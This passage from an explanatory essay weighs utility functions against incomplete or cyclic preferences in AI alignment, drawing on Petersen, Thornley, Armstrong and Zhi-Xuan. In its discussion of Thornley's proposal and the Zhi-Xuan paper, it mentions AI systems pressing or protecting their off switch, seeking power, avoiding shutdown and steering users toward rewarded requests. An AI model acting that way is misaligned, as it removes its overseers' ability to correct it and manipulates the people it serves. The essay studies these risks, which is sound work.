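Following the rule might gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. For example, someone who has left A for E will always turn A down. Petersen replies by describing a mule that cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will go, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

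The problem is harder when new options appear that the person didn't foresee. Suppose the options fall into groups, where the person can compare any two in the same group but none in different groups. Petersen proves that even with unforeseen options, if preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, at least one option in each group always remains open. For the six jobs, once the person has ranked A to D completely, these are E and the best of those four.

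Petersen wrote this in support of a proposal by Elliott Thornley for AI systems that have no preference between someone pressing their off switch and nobody pressing it. Such a system would not spend resources on either outcome. A commenter objected that the rule may not achieve this, because a system that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it may still press the switch or protect it, just as a system with complete preferences would. On this view, safety depends on what the system does, not on which other plans it could have picked. Petersen answered that the rule preserves the preference gaps that the proposal needs, but had not yet combined it with the proposal's other requirements.

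### Stability and transfer

Armstrong says in his research agenda that he wants a utility function because utility functions seem much more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself, rather than because of money pumps. An agent that maximises a utility function will usually refuse to replace it, since pursuing different goals would give worse results by its current function. Someone with cyclic preferences among A, B and C has no such standard. If they could edit their own preferences, the option that ended up on top might depend on which choice they faced first. Armstrong expects human preferences to become fixed in the near future, and he would rather design a stable version now than let an unstable one change at random until it settles.

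This argument for choosing a utility function deliberately is only as strong as the claim that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable. Petersen's result weakens that claim by removing one source of pressure to complete incomplete preferences. It doesn't help anyone whose preferences are cyclic.

Many people would also object to fixed preferences, because they see moral growth as part of who they are. Some growth needs no change in values. For example, someone who supports anarchism only if it helps humanity flourish can change their mind when they learn more about its effects. But Armstrong thinks that programming people's values to become gradually less selfish "feels like a cheat", since we would already know where those values would end up. Resources spent on leaving real room for change cannot go towards satisfying present preferences. Some people would gladly accept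 this tradeoff, but Armstrong doubts that his procedure could handle it by itself.

The function also has to describe the person at some particular time. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period, but a short period would give too much weight to passing urges, while a long one would leave more time for the person's preferences to drift or be manipulated.

Armstrong's other reason is that utility functions are easier to move between agents or situations than other kinds of goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that compactness is valuable. A list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and give little guidance about a choice that isn't on it.

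But a utility function records how much someone prefers one thing to another, not why, so we can't use scores for six jobs to work out the score of a seventh. Armstrong's own procedure avoids the worst of this problem by starting from judgements about one respect at a time, so its function also covers new situations. Converting every goal into scores for states of the world can still introduce errors. A commenter on his agenda gives the example of a designer who can recognise whether an AI's way of making decisions leaves it open to correction. To put this into a utility function, the designer must first work out which states of the world lead to which ways of deciding, then turn the judgement about correction into a number, and could make a mistake at either step.

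### Values that do not share a scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing human preferences with any utility function. They imagine a person who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have no ranking of the two. A utility function must give each country a number, which implies that freedom and security can always be traded at some rate. The paper cites experiments that found incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations of what people prefer.

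The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages instead of with one function. Someone comparing jobs might first rank them separately by pay, interest and commute. They would then weigh these rankings against each other as far as they are willing to, which may leave some pairs unranked, and finally choose using the resulting ordering. This model keeps the reasons for a preference and shows where the person hasn't settled a conflict.

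The paper also argues that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory. Many utility functions take more computation to maximise than any agent could perform, so a sensible agent may not try. The theory also predicts little, because even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to leave an AI system's preferences incomplete. First, a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before those people had formed a view. The second reason is safety, because researchers have found that, for a wide range of utility functions, utility maximisers tend to seek power and avoid being shut down.

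Their proposal resembles deliberately leaving the offset between linked classes undetermined. Suppose an AI assistant maximises its total reward, earning 5 for each essay and 3 for each repaired program. It then has an incentive to talk its user into asking for essays. The incentive disappears if the system ranks essays against each other and repairs against each other, but does not rank a day of essays against a day of repairs. Armstrong's equal-average rule would bring the incentive back whenever one day's work scored above its class average and the other's below.

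The paper does not claim that a consistent maximiser can never be safe, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build this sort of incompleteness into a system at scale. It also accepts utility functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Someone who wants a quick shortlist of jobs might well be willing to do that.

### Whether a cycle is a mistake

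Much of the disagreement is about what a cycle in someone's preferences represents. One forum participant doubts that money pumps are the real objection to cyclic preferences, but thinks such preferences would be so strange that we can assume people's true preferences are transitive. Another replies that there is no single way to extract a person's true preferences, and would have an AI keep several conflicting models of each person. If one of the preferences in the cycle was a mistake, the first view is right, and removing the cycle recovers what the person meant. If the person was torn between two things they value, removing the cycle resolves a conflict that they haven't resolved themselves.

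*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also allows some answers to be discounted. It calls for models of human choice that account for limited time and attention, and that give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. So both sides could accept the same test of a cycle, which is whether it remains after the person sees it and thinks about it.

Kirchner's reader suggested that an AI should point out contradictions and ask about them, and Armstrong's agenda allows this. If someone would resolve a contradiction the same way whenever it came up, Armstrong would count that as a preference about their preferences and use it to repair the inconsistency.

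The way the interviewer asks still matters, because a person who ranks jobs A, B and C all at once cannot produce a cycle. Showing all three together would therefore remove the contradiction whether or not it was a mistake. One participant in the discussion of Aird and Shovelain's vector fields suggests matching the question to the choice the person will face. A full ranking suits someone who will choose from all the jobs at once. If the offers will arrive in pairs, the pairwise answers may be the relevant ones, even if they form a cycle.

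This works for six jobs, but nobody can rank every state of the world, and an AI that affects millions of people cannot ask each of them about every conflict.

### How much harm a wrong repair does

In the same discussion, a critic called repair "precisely the wrong thing" to attempt, arguing that once people reduce their values to one utility function and build something much more powerful than themselves to maximise it, they no longer decide what happens. The critic accepts that a maximiser with exactly the right function would do at least as well as any other agent, but worries about a function that is slightly wrong.

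A more powerful maximiser can choose among more outcomes, so it is more likely to pick one that the utility function overrates, even if the function is equally accurate. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 and all the others are worth 0, but the function scores each outcome with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. Among 100 worthless outcomes, the highest score averages about 7.5, so the AI will usually pick the good one. Among a million, the highest score averages about 14.6, so the AI will nearly always pick a worthless one.

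The critic sketches an alternative, a "referee" that acts on group preferences without a utility function. It promotes any change that would help someone and hurt nobody. It blocks other changes that a majority opposes, except where the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have job A, somebody proposes job B, and their majority preferences form a cycle. Because of the cycle, the referee doesn't block the switch to B, even though a majority prefers A. The critic doesn't offer the referee as an ideal, and points out that it would leave an existing tyrant in place.

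Another participant replied that if the referee finds $100 in the street, giving it to either Ann or Ben would help one of them and hurt nobody. To choose between them, the referee must weigh one person against the other, and such weights amount to a joint utility function. The participant also argued that consistency need not rule out any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent system could reach, since a consistent ranking can put that outcome at the top. If we want other people to keep their power to choose, a utility function can include that too.

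These replies are correct about what a utility function can express, but the critic worried that we might write down the wrong one. The worry is also more about ranking too many outcomes than about being consistent. An agent can leave many outcomes unranked, and so let other people decide among them, without having cyclic preferences.

Armstrong thinks that even a rough approximation would avoid the worst results. For example, an AI might end all human contact because contact can be painful, but a world of total loneliness clearly goes against most people's preferences. He argues that if we can see this, so can a very intelligent AI that is trying to work out what a full synthesis of those preferences would be. This gives some protection against outcomes that people's preferences plainly rule out. It gives much less where those preferences don't cover the choice, as with A and E, because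 the AI would find no objection.
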